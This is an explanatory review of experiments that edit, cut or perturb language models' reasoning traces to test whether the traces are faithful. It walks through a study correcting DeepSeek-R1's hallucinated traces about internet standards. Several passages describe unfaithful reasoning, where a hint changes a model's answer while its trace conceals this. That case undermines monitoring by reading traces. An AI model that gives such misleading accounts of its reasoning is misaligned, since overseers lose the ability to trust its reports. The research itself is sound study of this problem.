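# Measuring how interventions change reasoning traces and final answers in language models

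## Traces, answers and what it means to intervene

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from the prompt and everything it has already written. On a hard question, most current models write out step-by-step working before they state a conclusion. The working is the reasoning trace, or trace for short (much of the literature calls it the chain of thought), and the conclusion is the final answer. To learn what the trace contributes, researchers deliberately change the prompt, the trace, the model's internal state or its training, and record what happens. Each such change is an intervention, and an intervention that rewrites the text of the trace is an edit.

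Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model first runs Euclid's algorithm in a separate block (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21) and then gives 21 in its response. The user sees only a summary of the working, written by a second model, and no setting returns the original. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, reports a similar restriction on the OpenAI models it used. The provider bills for internal reasoning and sometimes returns a short summary, but never exposes the raw trace. Under one of the study's three prompt settings, half the summaries came back empty. Outsiders can't edit text that never leaves the provider, which is one reason so many of the experiments use open-weight models, whose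 parameters anyone can download.

In theory, writing out intermediate steps can extend what a model is able to compute. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, point out that a transformer, the usual architecture for these models, performs a fixed depth of computation for each token. A search whose length depends on the problem does not in general fit into one such pass, but with written steps the model can record a partial result and compute the next step from it. In an idealised analysis that they cite, a transformer with t(n) written steps on an input of length n can simulate any Turing machine computation of t(n) steps. A trace can therefore contribute to computing an answer, though this result does not show whether a given trace did.

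### Why the order on the page proves little

Anthropic's documentation tells developers that Claude "draws on" its thinking to produce the final answer. This is a causal claim, but Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the model samples the trace before the answer, "but this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one." They cut traces short and asked a 175-billion-parameter model for its answer. Although the trace always came before the answer, the full trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three of their eight tasks, and more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems.

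Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a model's final answer can be predicted before it writes a trace. They gave five small open-weight models four kinds of two-choice question, recorded each model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt, and used a linear probe to predict the answer from them. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). AUC exceeded 0.9 on most tasks. The exception was logical deduction, where it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Writing a trace also raised accuracy most on that task, so the models presumably compute much of the answer there while they write.

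Even when the probe finds an answer before the trace begins, two edits from the same paper show that the trace can still change that answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the trace with an ellipsis, the answer flipped at most 20% of the time in 18 of 20 pairings of model and task. When they substituted a trace that argued for the wrong option, every model flipped more than half its answers on one task, spotting anachronisms, although none of them had needed a trace to answer those questions. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) covers nine open-weight models and finds that the answer often settles internally at a different point from where the trace states it. In the most common mismatch, the model keeps writing out reasoning after the answer has settled.

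### Prompt, trace and answer as a causal graph

A small graph makes the possibilities explicit. It has three nodes, and the prompt can reach the final answer by two paths.

```
prompt ─────► trace ─────► final answer
   │                            ▲
   └────────────────────────────┘
```

The upper path is mediated, meaning that the prompt shapes the trace, which then shapes the answer. The lower path is direct, since the prompt is still in the model's context when it writes its answer and the model need not use the trace.

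In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) pose the toy problem of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical trace finds the hypotenuse, √(25 + 144) = 13, and adds the three sides to get 30. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may answer 32. The false line may have changed the answer directly, or it may have first corrupted the trace, which then led to 32.

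A prompt can affect the answer directly or through the trace. Changing the prompt and letting the model generate a new trace doesn't separate these two effects. Editing the trace while keeping the prompt fixed isolates the trace's effect on the answer, but doesn't show how the prompt shaped the trace. To isolate the prompt's direct effect, a researcher changes the prompt and forces the model to keep its old trace.

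Paul, West and colleagues (2024) built the experiments in *Making Reasoning Matter* on this idea, which they took from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for splitting an effect between paths. One of their questions is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. The altered version replaces Vulcan with Neptune, and each version has its own trace. They measure the direct effect by pairing the Neptune question with the Vulcan trace, and the indirect effect by pairing the Vulcan question with the Neptune trace.

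Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write the two quantities down for hints. Let $x$ be the prompt and $x_h$ the prompt with a hint added, $c$ and $c_h$ the traces that the model writes for each, and $p_h$ the probability that it then gives to the hinted answer. Averaging over questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[\,p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

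$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

To return to the triangle example with invented numbers, suppose the model gives "32" a probability of 0.02 with the clean prompt and clean trace, 0.30 with the hinted prompt and clean trace, 0.60 with the clean prompt and hinted trace, and 0.95 with the hinted prompt and hinted trace. The direct effect is 0.28 and the indirect effect is 0.58, which add up to 0.86, but the total change is 0.93. The remaining 0.07 arises because the hinted prompt and hinted trace reinforce each other, so it is a mistake to report the two effects as shares of the total change.

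Neither path is consistently stronger in measurements on real models. On grade-school mathematics, Paul and colleagues found that swapping the trace lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56 points, while swapping the question lowered it by about 1. For GPT-4, the drops were 21 and 30 points. On a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, however, swapping the trace had the larger effect on GPT-4, at 40 points against 22 for the question. These models are old and the exact values matter little now, but the reversal within one model is a reason not to describe any model in general as using or ignoring its traces. The way a hint is presented also matters. When Zaman and Srivastava attributed the hint to a Stanford professor and kept only traces that never mentioned it, the indirect effect was still clearly different from zero for all three of their main models on every task. When they hid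 the same kind of hint in the prompt's metadata, it acted mainly along the direct path.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, turn the graph into three requirements for a trace $C$ that carries the reasoning from prompt $P$ to answer $A$. The trace must be *sufficient*, meaning that little uncertainty about the answer remains once the trace is known ($H(A \mid C)$ is low). It must be *complete*, meaning that the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the trace is known ($I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$). It must also be *necessary*, meaning that disturbing the trace changes the answer. A trace can meet one requirement and fail another. Necessity is the reason for intervening, since reading finished transcripts cannot establish it.

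When an edit inserts a mistake into the trace, a capable model may still give the right answer. Most users would be pleased, but the answer did not follow from the written trace, so by the standard of necessity the result counts against the trace. Cox and colleagues note this tension. It eases if the model corrects the mistake in writing before it answers, so experimenters need the continuation (everything the model generates after the edit) as well as the final answer.

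### Correct, consistent, plausible, faithful

People often use the same word to praise a trace for four different properties. A trace is correct if its steps are true and valid, and consistent with its answer if those steps support it. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. The triangle can be used to distinguish all four.

| What the model does | Correct? | Supports its answer? | Plausible? | Faithful? |
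|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes 13, adds the sides, answers 30 from those steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writes the same words, but takes 30 from memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Miscalculates 25 + 144 as 159, gets about 12.6, answers 29.6 | No | Yes | Until checked | Yes |
| Writes 16 for the hypotenuse, silently uses 13 later, answers 30 | No | Only in part | Until checked | No |
| Copies the planted sum and answers 32, with no mention of the hint | No | Yes | Until checked | Disputed |

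The first two rows contain identical text, so no reader could tell them apart from the text alone. People tend to forget the third row, where the trace is wrong but faithful. For someone debugging a model, this is the most useful kind of wrong trace. The fourth and fifth rows come from Barez and colleagues, who count both as failures of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava would object to the fifth. They argue that a trace compresses a vast computation into a few sentences, so leaving something out makes it incomplete rather than false.

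The second row has a close relative in practice. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers followed the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. The model's own account of how it got there was the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That account is correct, convincing and consistent with 95, and it describes a procedure that the researchers did not find. (The model gave it after the answer, so it is an explanation and not strictly a trace.)

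Accuracy is no substitute for measuring faithfulness either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured both and found no consistently clear association between unfaithful traces and wrong answers across its models and datasets. Papers also define "faithfulness" differently. Paul and colleagues mean how reliably a model uses its steps to reach a *correct* answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) first defines a trace as faithful when its steps and solution match the true ones, which is correctness in the terms above. It then adds a stricter definition based on interventions, because a matching trace could still be an after-the-fact justification.

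Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which is about explanations of language-processing models in general. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Jacovi and Goldberg warn that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Asking people to rate an explanation's quality therefore measures plausibility.

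They extend this to a test that sounds much safer, which is whether an explanation helps people do their job. A system could highlight words in its input as the supposed reasons for its output, choosing random content words when the output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs that come with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights explain how the model reached its output. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) applies the same concern to single steps of a trace, comparing how important each step is judged to be with how important it actually is.

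Despite the warning, people can still score these experiments by recording, for example, that an answer went from 30 to 32 or that a trace mentions a hint, although even this scoring has its limits. They can't establish where an answer came from by reading the trace. Jacovi and Goldberg also asked researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. The practical question is how faithful a trace is for a given model and kind of input.

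A hallucination is an individual statement that is false or unsupported and that the model presents as fact, so a trace may contain one and still end in the right answer. Definitions also vary, sometimes a great deal. Cox and colleagues pushed models toward wrong answers by altering their internal activations, and one model then wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Most people would call that a hallucination, but Cox and colleagues call it "confabulation", a false premise from which the conclusion does follow. They use "hallucination" only for traces with a false premise and a conclusion that does not follow. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the scorer used.

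### Four outcomes of one intervention

Most papers lead with a single number, often the share of cases in which the final answer changed. But an intervention can change the trace, the answer, both or neither, so each case falls into one of four cells in the table. For an edit, "trace" in the table means only the text that follows the edited step, because the edit always changes the step itself.

| | Final answer changes | Final answer stays the same |
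|---|---|---|
| **Trace changes** | The false sum enters the triangle trace and the answer becomes 32. The trace may have carried the effect, or the prompt may have altered both separately. | The model takes another route, or repairs an error, and still reaches 30. Or the answer never depended on the trace. |
| **Trace stays the same** | The answer becomes 32 beneath working that still gives 30. This points to the direct path. | The intervention had no visible effect. It may have been too weak, or the model may have ignored it. |

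The lower left cell worries people who monitor models by reading their traces. Jia and colleagues open with an example in which a misleading hint changes the answer while the trace stays nearly the same, with no acknowledgement of the hint. The upper right cell is the hardest to interpret, so *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) scores the stability of answers and reasoning separately. It cites earlier work in which larger models gave stable answers even though their reasoning varied.

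Suppose two models each answer 100 questions with and without a hint, and the hint changes each model's answer on 40 of them. The first model's trace changes on those same 40 questions and no others. The second model's trace changes on only 5 of the 40, so someone reading its traces would see no sign of the hint's effect on the other 35. If the second model's trace also changes on 35 questions where its answer stays the same, both models have an answer change rate of 40% and a trace change rate of 40%. Only the joint counts, which record how often the trace and answer change together and how often each changes alone, distinguish the two models. These counts also need a baseline, because a model that samples its words at random will sometimes change its trace or answer without any intervention.

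## A complete experiment: correcting a mistaken trace and scoring six outcomes

Counting changed traces and changed answers misses much of what can happen after a researcher inserts a correction into a mistaken trace. The model may repeat the correction but not use it, or base its whole continuation on it and still answer wrongly. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people score six outcomes for each of 150 edited cases. The experiment is small and lacks an important control, but the paper gives a rule for every score, so a reader can follow one edit from the choice of question to the final scores.

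### Questions with checkable answers

Correcting a trace requires knowing what is true, so Lu and colleagues took every question from the Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that set out the internet's technical standards. RFCs are public, and each one opens with its title, author, date and the number of any earlier RFC it replaces, or "obsoletes". An annotator can settle most disputes by opening the document.

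The researchers put two kinds of question to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from early 2025, and sampled several answers to each.

Type I questions contain no mistake. They follow fixed templates, such as who wrote a given RFC, when it came out or which RFC it replaced. The model probably saw the answer in training, since RFCs are freely available online, but it still gets the answer wrong. A Type I fact $k$ satisfies $k \in \mathcal{D}$ and $k \notin \mathcal{K}_M$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data and $\mathcal{K}_M$ is what the model learned from it. The researchers assume the first condition and infer the second from the model's behaviour. A question qualified if the sampled answers agreed with one another and were wrong, which was true of 439 of the 702 template questions.

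Type II questions have three false statements built in. One such question is why "SRH nodes" must validate UDP checksums to prevent HMAC spoofing. An SRH is a header that lists stops on a data packet's route, a UDP checksum catches accidental damage in transit, and an HMAC is a code, made with a secret key, that reveals tampering. The question rests on the false premise that the checksum helps protect the HMAC, and all three false statements are versions of that premise. DeepSeek-R1's trace starts with sound definitions and includes the point that altering the HMAC without the key should make it invalid, but it then gives an explanation of why the standard would require the check.

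An answer to a Type II question counts as a hallucination unless it corrects all three false statements, so a model that catches two of them still fails. By this rule 484 of 863 questions produced hallucinations, and only 92 produced answers that corrected everything. (The other 287 went into neither group.)

In a Type I case, the falsehood first appears in the trace, so editing the trace can remove it. In a Type II case, the falsehood is already in the prompt, so it can still reach the answer by the direct path from prompt to answer, even after the trace is edited.

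Lu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 on a selection of these questions, giving each model three attempts per question. Claude hallucinated at least twice on 73.3% of the Type I questions and 50% of the Type II questions. Qwen3 did so on 100% and 63.3%, respectively. DeepSeek-R1's results had influenced which questions were selected, so these rates can't be used to rank the three models. The editing experiment used only DeepSeek-R1's traces.

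### From 70 traces to 150 cases

For the experiment, the researchers chose 70 traces, 40 that had led to hallucinated answers and 30 that had not. To find where the reasoning first went wrong in each of the 40, they gave OpenAI's o3 model the question, the trace, the answer, reference passages and any planted falsehoods, and asked it for the first full declarative sentence that contradicts fact. They told o3 to skip restatements of the task and indirect questions, presumably because an indirect question, such as whether RFC 3866 replaced RFC 822, doesn't assert anything.

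They ran this search five times and kept a trace only if o3 returned the same sentence every time. A person then checked the result. This filter makes the location of the first false sentence more reliable, but it probably also biases the sample. A trace that goes wrong gradually, through a series of half-guesses, has no obvious first false sentence, so it is more likely to be excluded. The 40 remaining traces likely have one clear initial mistake, which is probably easier to correct.

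Next, o3 wrote a correction in the voice of the trace, with hesitations such as "Hmm...", and placed it at three different points in separate versions of the trace:

- **Before** the first false sentence, to steer the model away from the error.
- **At** the false sentence, as an instant correction.
- **After** the false sentence, in the manner of second thoughts.

In each version, the researchers discarded the original trace after the point where they inserted the correction. A second model then continued from the correction to a new final answer. This model had 14 billion parameters and was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained to imitate the larger model's outputs.

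Because of the cut, the three versions differ in more than timing. When the correction comes before the false sentence, the cut removes that sentence and everything the original model built on it. A later correction leaves the false sentence for the second model to read, perhaps with several more that depend on it.

The 30 correct traces went through the procedure in reverse. The researchers picked an early point in each by hand, inserted a false statement that they had written themselves, cut the trace there and had it continued. Each of these traces received one edit, and each of the 40 hallucinated traces received three, which gives the number of cases that the annotators scored:

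$$40 \times 3 + 30 \times 1 = 150$$

The 150 cases come from only 70 traces. The three versions of each hallucinated trace share a question and an opening, so they are not independent tests.

### Six marks for one edited trace

Two experts scored each case separately, then discussed any disagreements. A third expert settled any that remained.

The paper's appendix prints DeepSeek-R1's trace for a Type I question, which asks what RFC was obsoleted by RFC 3866. RFC 3866 covers language tags in LDAP, a protocol for looking up directory entries, and replaced RFC 2596. DeepSeek-R1 instead described it as being about email headers. The trace goes through several email standards, quotes a made-up search result that confirms the false title, and concludes that RFC 3866 "does not obsolete any RFC but updates RFC 2822".

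The appendix shows this trace without an edit, so the edit and continuation below are invented. Claims 1 to 4 condense the start of the real trace. Claim 5 corrects the trace at its first false sentence, and the second model writes everything after claim 5.

1. RFCs are documents that the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes.
2. An RFC becomes obsolete when a newer one replaces it.
3. RFC 3866 must therefore have replaced an older RFC.
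4. Its header would show which one.
5. Hmm, the actual title of RFC 3866 is "Language Tags and Ranges in the Lightweight Directory Access Protocol (LDAP)".
6. So it belongs with the LDAP standards and has nothing to do with email.
7. The main LDAP protocol document at the time was RFC 2251.
8. Language tags add something to that protocol without replacing it.
9. Perhaps the question contains a mistake.
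10. So RFC 3866 updates RFC 2251 and obsoletes nothing.

The model's new final answer is that RFC 3866 does not obsolete any RFC but updates RFC 2251. The annotators' rules would give these marks:

| Outcome | Rule | Mark in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The correction appears word for word in the revised trace, or the trace clearly integrates it | Adopted |
| Trace change | Any branch of the reasoning after the insertion departs from the original | Changed, from email to LDAP |
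| Answer change | The content or the conclusion of the final answer differs from the original | Changed, from RFC 2822 to RFC 2251 |
| Trace-answer consistency | The revised trace logically supports the new answer, without contradiction | Consistent |
| Propagation | Later claims or tokens that build on the correction, divided by the length of the whole trace | 4 of 10 claims (6, 7, 8 and 10), or 40% |
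| Persistence | The new answer still contains a factual error | Persistent |

Every mark except the last looks like a success, but the answer is as wrong as before. If the second model had recalled RFC 2596 at claim 7 and answered with it, the persistence mark would have flipped and the other five would hardly have changed. A model can therefore adopt an intervention without correcting its answer, even when the trace contains no contradiction.

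The example also shows that the adoption rule is imprecise. Taken literally, the rule counts every edit as adopted, because the inserted sentence is itself part of the revised trace. Lu and colleagues report an adoption rate well below 100%, so the annotators must have looked for the correction in the text that followed. Even then, a model that repeats the correction to dismiss it might count as having adopted it.

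Answer change is also broad. Both versions of the answer conclude that RFC 3866 obsoleted nothing and differ only in the surrounding detail, so the example would count as unchanged under a rule based only on the conclusion. Trace change is broader still, and annotators will record it in nearly every case because the second model writes all the later text from scratch.

The propagation rate can differ depending on whether it is measured in claims or tokens, since some claims are much longer than others. The length of the trace includes the text before the edit, so the rate in this example could not have risen above 50%. The rule for persistence is stricter, because any factual error in the new answer counts as persistence, even one unrelated to the corrected sentence.

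Lu and colleagues wrote all six rules for corrections, so the rules fit the 30 correct traces less well. In those traces, adoption is a failure because the model has accepted a falsehood, and there is no earlier error that could persist. An adoption rate that combined correct and mistaken traces would count both failures and successes as adoption.

### Most corrections entered the trace, and few repaired the answer

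Lu and colleagues report that the continuations accepted 71.83% of the edits but that only 22.5% of cases reversed the hallucination. (The first figure does not correspond to a whole number of cases out of either 120 or 150, so its denominator is uncertain.) If both percentages describe the same set of cases, they also put a floor under the overlap. Even if every repaired answer came from a trace that had adopted the correction,

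$$71.83\% - 22.5\% = 49.33\%$$

of cases adopted it and still ended in a wrong answer. The true share would be higher if some answers came right without adoption.

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's account of the failures. After describing one partial success and one full success, Lu and colleagues write that in most other cases the model rejects the correction outright and then introduces new errors. But if the model adopted 71.83% of the edits, it can have rejected no more than 28.17%. Judging by the published figures, the most common failure looks like the RFC 3866 example, where the correction appears in the trace but the answer contains an error. The description and the figures are consistent only if the model repeated many of the adopted corrections and then dropped them.

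The paper diagrams edited versions of one hallucinated trace, all of which replace the same early claim with a correction, but the results vary. In one version, the model accepts the correction and drops a later false claim, but another false claim remains and the answer is only partly better. In a second, the model rejects the correction in its next step and then makes an error that was not in the original trace. In the successful version, the model uses the correction in new reasoning and later catches a separate error of its own. This additional error suggests that one correction was often not enough, because these traces tended to contain more than one mistake.

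Edits made early in the trace changed the subsequent reasoning more than edits made late in it. Lu and colleagues interpret this as influence decaying along the trace. They may be right, but the position of the cut could explain the pattern more simply. An edit before the first false sentence removes all of the mistaken text and leaves the second model more to write than an edit after it, which keeps some of the mistake. Some of the pattern could therefore appear even if the correction had no influence. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could cut the trace at one fixed point and vary only the text before it.

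Edited Type II cases had a higher adoption rate than edited Type I cases and fewer hallucinations in the new answers. This is a little surprising, since the Type II prompts still contained the planted falsehoods. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model is less confident about Type II material and so accepts corrections more easily. The difference may also arise because the model has to reject some premises to repair a Type II answer, and the correction may give it a reason to do so. Repairing a Type I answer often requires it to produce a particular number, name or date.

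Lu and colleagues also report two figures, 80% and 48.33%, without labeling them. The figures appear in a discussion of how often the trace diverges from the final answer, "especially under complex *Type II* settings", so they concern trace-answer consistency, not adoption or persistence. If they are consistency rates, the trace supported the answer in 80% of Type I cases and 48.33% of Type II cases. If they are divergence rates, the trace failed to support the answer in 80% of Type II cases and 48.33% of Type I cases, which means consistency was 20% for Type II and 51.67% for Type I. The first reading is likelier because the annotators scored consistency. Type II is less consistent on either reading, but its consistency rate could be 48.33% or 20%, so anyone quoting the figures should say which reading they are using.

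In three worked cases, a false statement is inserted into a correct trace, and the responses range from full acceptance to immediate rejection. In the first, the model bases further false claims on the statement, corrects one of them, and carries another into its answer. In the second, it accepts the statement but drops it after a few steps, and both trace and answer end up close to the original. In the third, it rejects the statement at once, and its answer remains correct although its later reasoning changes a good deal. Measured by answer change rate, the third model would appear unaffected, even though it explicitly rejects the statement in its continuation.

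### "Chain disloyalty" and a simpler explanation

Lu and colleagues use "chain disloyalty" for the gap between adoption and repair, where a trace continues on its mistaken course even when the edit is made where the error began. They attribute this partly to the prompt, because the model keeps returning to the prompt's wording. They also argue that the model has little to connect the correction to, because the correction did not come from its own knowledge. They call this second problem a lack of metacognition (a model's grasp of what it does and doesn't know).

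They express the pull of the prompt as a formula for how the model's confidence in a claim changes when it comes back to that claim later in the trace:

$$\Delta\,\text{conf} = \alpha f + (1 - \alpha)\, g$$

Here $f$ is the support or doubt that comes from nearby reasoning, $g$ increases with how closely the claim matches the prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. If $g$ dominates, revisiting a false claim that echoes the question makes the model more confident in it. This would explain why a Type II trace can contain the correct definitions followed by arguments for disregarding them. But Lu and colleagues measured none of the quantities in the formula. They acknowledge that their findings about confidence rest on qualitative audits, and they leave a quantitative test to future work.

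Much of the gap may arise simply because the correction does not contain the answer. It addresses the first false sentence, which in the RFC 3866 example is about the document's title. A model that accepts the true title will still answer wrongly if it doesn't know that RFC 3866 replaced RFC 2596. The same problem arises on a Type II question when the correction fixes one planted falsehood but not the other two, because the annotators marked an answer as persistent if it contained any factual error. Inserting the answer itself ("RFC 3866 replaced RFC 2596") in place of the title would test this explanation. If the model still gave the old answer, that would be good evidence of resistance to correction.

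The choice of the second model makes ignorance more likely. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mistaken traces, but a much smaller 14-billion-parameter model had to repair them. Smaller models generally retain fewer obscure facts, such as the publication details of old technical standards. The smaller model also never made the mistake itself. It was given another model's reasoning with a sentence added, so the 22.5% measures how well a small model recovers from another model's error. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), however, is about disturbances to a model's own reasoning. The published results can't show that DeepSeek-R1 resists correction without a version of the experiment in which it continues its own traces.

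Lu and colleagues compare each edited case with DeepSeek-R1's original trace and answer. They do not describe a control run in which the smaller model continues from the same cut with nothing inserted. Without this baseline, the trace change and answer change rates are very hard to interpret, because switching models can change the text even without an edit.

This problem probably affects the 22.5% less, at least for Type I. Those questions qualified because DeepSeek-R1 consistently got them wrong, and a smaller model trained on its outputs is unlikely to know many of the answers. When a Type I answer became correct, the correction probably helped. The correction's effect is less clear for Type II, because cutting the trace before its first false sentence gives the second model a new chance to notice that the question's premises are false, and it might sometimes have done so without the correction.

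## Ways to intervene and the controls each one needs

Lu and colleagues' experiment lacked one kind of control, a run without a correction. Other interventions have different side effects, so they need different controls. For example, cutting a trace short may delete the only sentence that states the answer, and changing a model's parameters may damage knowledge unrelated to the question.

Two controls are useful for almost every intervention. One is a resampling baseline, which measures how often the trace or answer changes when the model is run again with no intervention. The other is a placebo edit, which changes the text but not the meaning of the reasoning or the correct answer. In the example of the triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, changing the hypotenuse in the trace from 13 to 14 should change the perimeter the model gives from 30 to 31, if the model uses the trace. The answer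 should stay at 30 if the edit only rewords "the hypotenuse is 13 cm" as "the longest side measures 13 cm". A model that changes its answer equally often after both edits is probably reacting to the disturbance rather than to the value in the trace. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) applies both kinds of edit to the same tasks and uses a program to compute the correct answer for each.

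A model can also pass a placebo test by ignoring edits. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) edits one premise in questions about which points of a network can be reached. Late in training, on 345 matched questions, accuracy was 96.8% when the edit preserved the answer and 20.9% when the edit changed it. A model that knew every original answer and ignored the edits would score 100% and 0%. So a placebo result means little without results from edits that change the answer.

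### Answer at once, or go on reasoning

The researcher's most important choice is whether to force an answer right after the edit, by appending words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", or to let the model continue reasoning first.

Forcing the model to answer immediately tests whether its answer depends on the text as it stands. If the edited triangle trace stops at a hypotenuse of 14 and the model answers 31, it used the edited number. If it answers 30, it either ignored the number or recomputed it without showing the work. If the model is allowed to continue reasoning, it might instead write "Wait, 25 + 144 is 169, so that should be 13" and then answer 30. The answer is the same, but the written correction shows that the model took the edited step into account.

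Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) used both approaches in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*. Many reasoning models write a private draft, then an answer that can include further explanation. They changed the draft's conclusion and compared the answer the model gave immediately with the one it gave after explaining itself freely. If the two differed, the model had done some additional reasoning during the answer stage.

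Xiong and colleagues also inserted misleading steps in the middle of drafts and let the models continue. Some of these steps relabelled the options of a multiple-choice question (A became B, B became C), so the researchers knew in advance which answer would follow if the model accepted the step. Another model then judged whether the continuation openly corrected the step or followed it. They count a response as faithful if the draft reaches the original conclusion after correcting the step, or the shifted conclusion after following it. This avoids penalising a model that openly corrects a mistake.

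### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

**Truncation** removes the end of the trace and keeps the question and the earlier steps fixed. Lanham and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence in turn, starting from an empty trace, and forced an answer each time. This tests whether the answer was already settled before the later steps. If a truncated trace gives the original answer, the model could have reached that answer without the remaining steps, but it may still have used them when it wrote the full trace. The empty trace is an essential control because it shows how often the model can answer from the question alone.

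**An inserted mistake** changes the content of one step. Lanham and colleagues had a language model write a faulty version of one sentence, deleted everything after it and let the original model continue. In one algebra problem, the mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The answer changed, but a multiple-choice score would not show that the model had calculated 6%. The inserted sentences were plausible mistakes "at least 80% of the time", so up to a fifth of the edits may have contained no real error. If a model accepts a sentence with no error and keeps its answer, the test counts this as evidence that the trace didn't matter, even though the model had no reason to change its answer.

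The rate at which a model handles inserted mistakes faithfully also depends partly on how they are phrased. When Xiong and colleagues inserted the relabelled options as an ordinary next step, the model QwQ-32B handled them faithfully 40% of the time on a set of graduate-level science questions. When they phrased the same kind of step as a second thought, it did so 69% of the time.

An edit is easier to interpret when it has exactly one correct consequence. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate steps into the answer. In one task, the model fills in a marking rubric for a chemistry answer and the score is the sum of the entries, so flipping an entry changes the correct score. The models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, which fits the low repair rate in Lu and colleagues'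 experiment. But a model might use the new rubric and add it up wrongly, which could be mistaken for ignoring the edit. As a control, Somov and colleagues let the models pass the rubric to an external tool that did the sum, and most of the failures disappeared.

**Paraphrasing** a trace changes its wording but keeps its content. This tests whether the model's phrasing carries information that a human reader would miss. Lanham and colleagues reworded the beginning of each trace and let the model write the rest, and accuracy stayed similar. However, their traces averaged only four sentences, while newer reasoning models write far longer ones, full of hesitations.

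Paraphrase may not be a neutral placebo, even when it preserves the content of a trace. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* tested seven kinds of edit on nine open-weight models, with each model continuing from its own edited trace. The models usually recovered from random characters, Wikipedia paragraphs and invented mathematical facts. Paraphrase, which the researchers had classed as benign, lowered accuracy. It also suppressed expressions such as "wait" and "let me check", which tend to come before a model corrects itself. The loss of these expressions is a plausible cause, since the researchers compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to check that the content survived. However, paraphrase rewrote the whole trace up to the chosen point, while every other edit affected a single step, so some of the harm may come from changing more text.

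**Filler text** replaces the whole trace with something meaningless, such as a row of dots. This keeps the amount of text roughly fixed, so it tests whether a trace helps only because it gives the model more tokens over which to compute. Lanham and colleagues tried filler of lengths from zero up to that of the longest trace and found no gain in accuracy. On two tasks accuracy dropped slightly, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training. The result can't show that extra computation is useless in general, because a model that can't make use of unfamiliar dots might still use the extra tokens in ordinary sentences for computation that the text doesn't show.

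### When the trace ends by stating the answer

Some tests corrupt one part of a trace, keep the rest and then force an answer. This makes the trace contradict itself. For example, it may give the hypotenuse as 14 but still end with "The answer is 30", which the model can simply copy.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured how much a final answer statement affects the results of corrupting a solution. Garcia took worked solutions to grade-school word problems, most of which end by stating the answer, and corrupted one third of each solution at a time by swapping plus for minus or adding one to numbers. Garcia then asked a small open-weight model, Qwen 2.5-3B, for the answer. Accuracy stayed at 97% or 98% with the first or middle third corrupted, but fell from 97% to 21% with the last third corrupted. When Garcia removed the answer statement and repeated the test on 300 problems,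 corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%. Most of the original 76-point drop therefore appears to depend on the answer statement, and isn't good evidence that the important reasoning happens at the end.

A second experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, with 300 problems in each cell. The figures are the model's accuracy.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
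|---|---|---|
| **Correct reasoning** | 100% | 40% |
| **Corrupted reasoning** | 95% | 2% |

The answer line has the larger effect, but the model also makes some use of the reasoning steps. When the answer line is wrong, correct reasoning raises accuracy from 2% to 40%. Garcia describes the effect of the reasoning as only a few points, which is true only in the left column.

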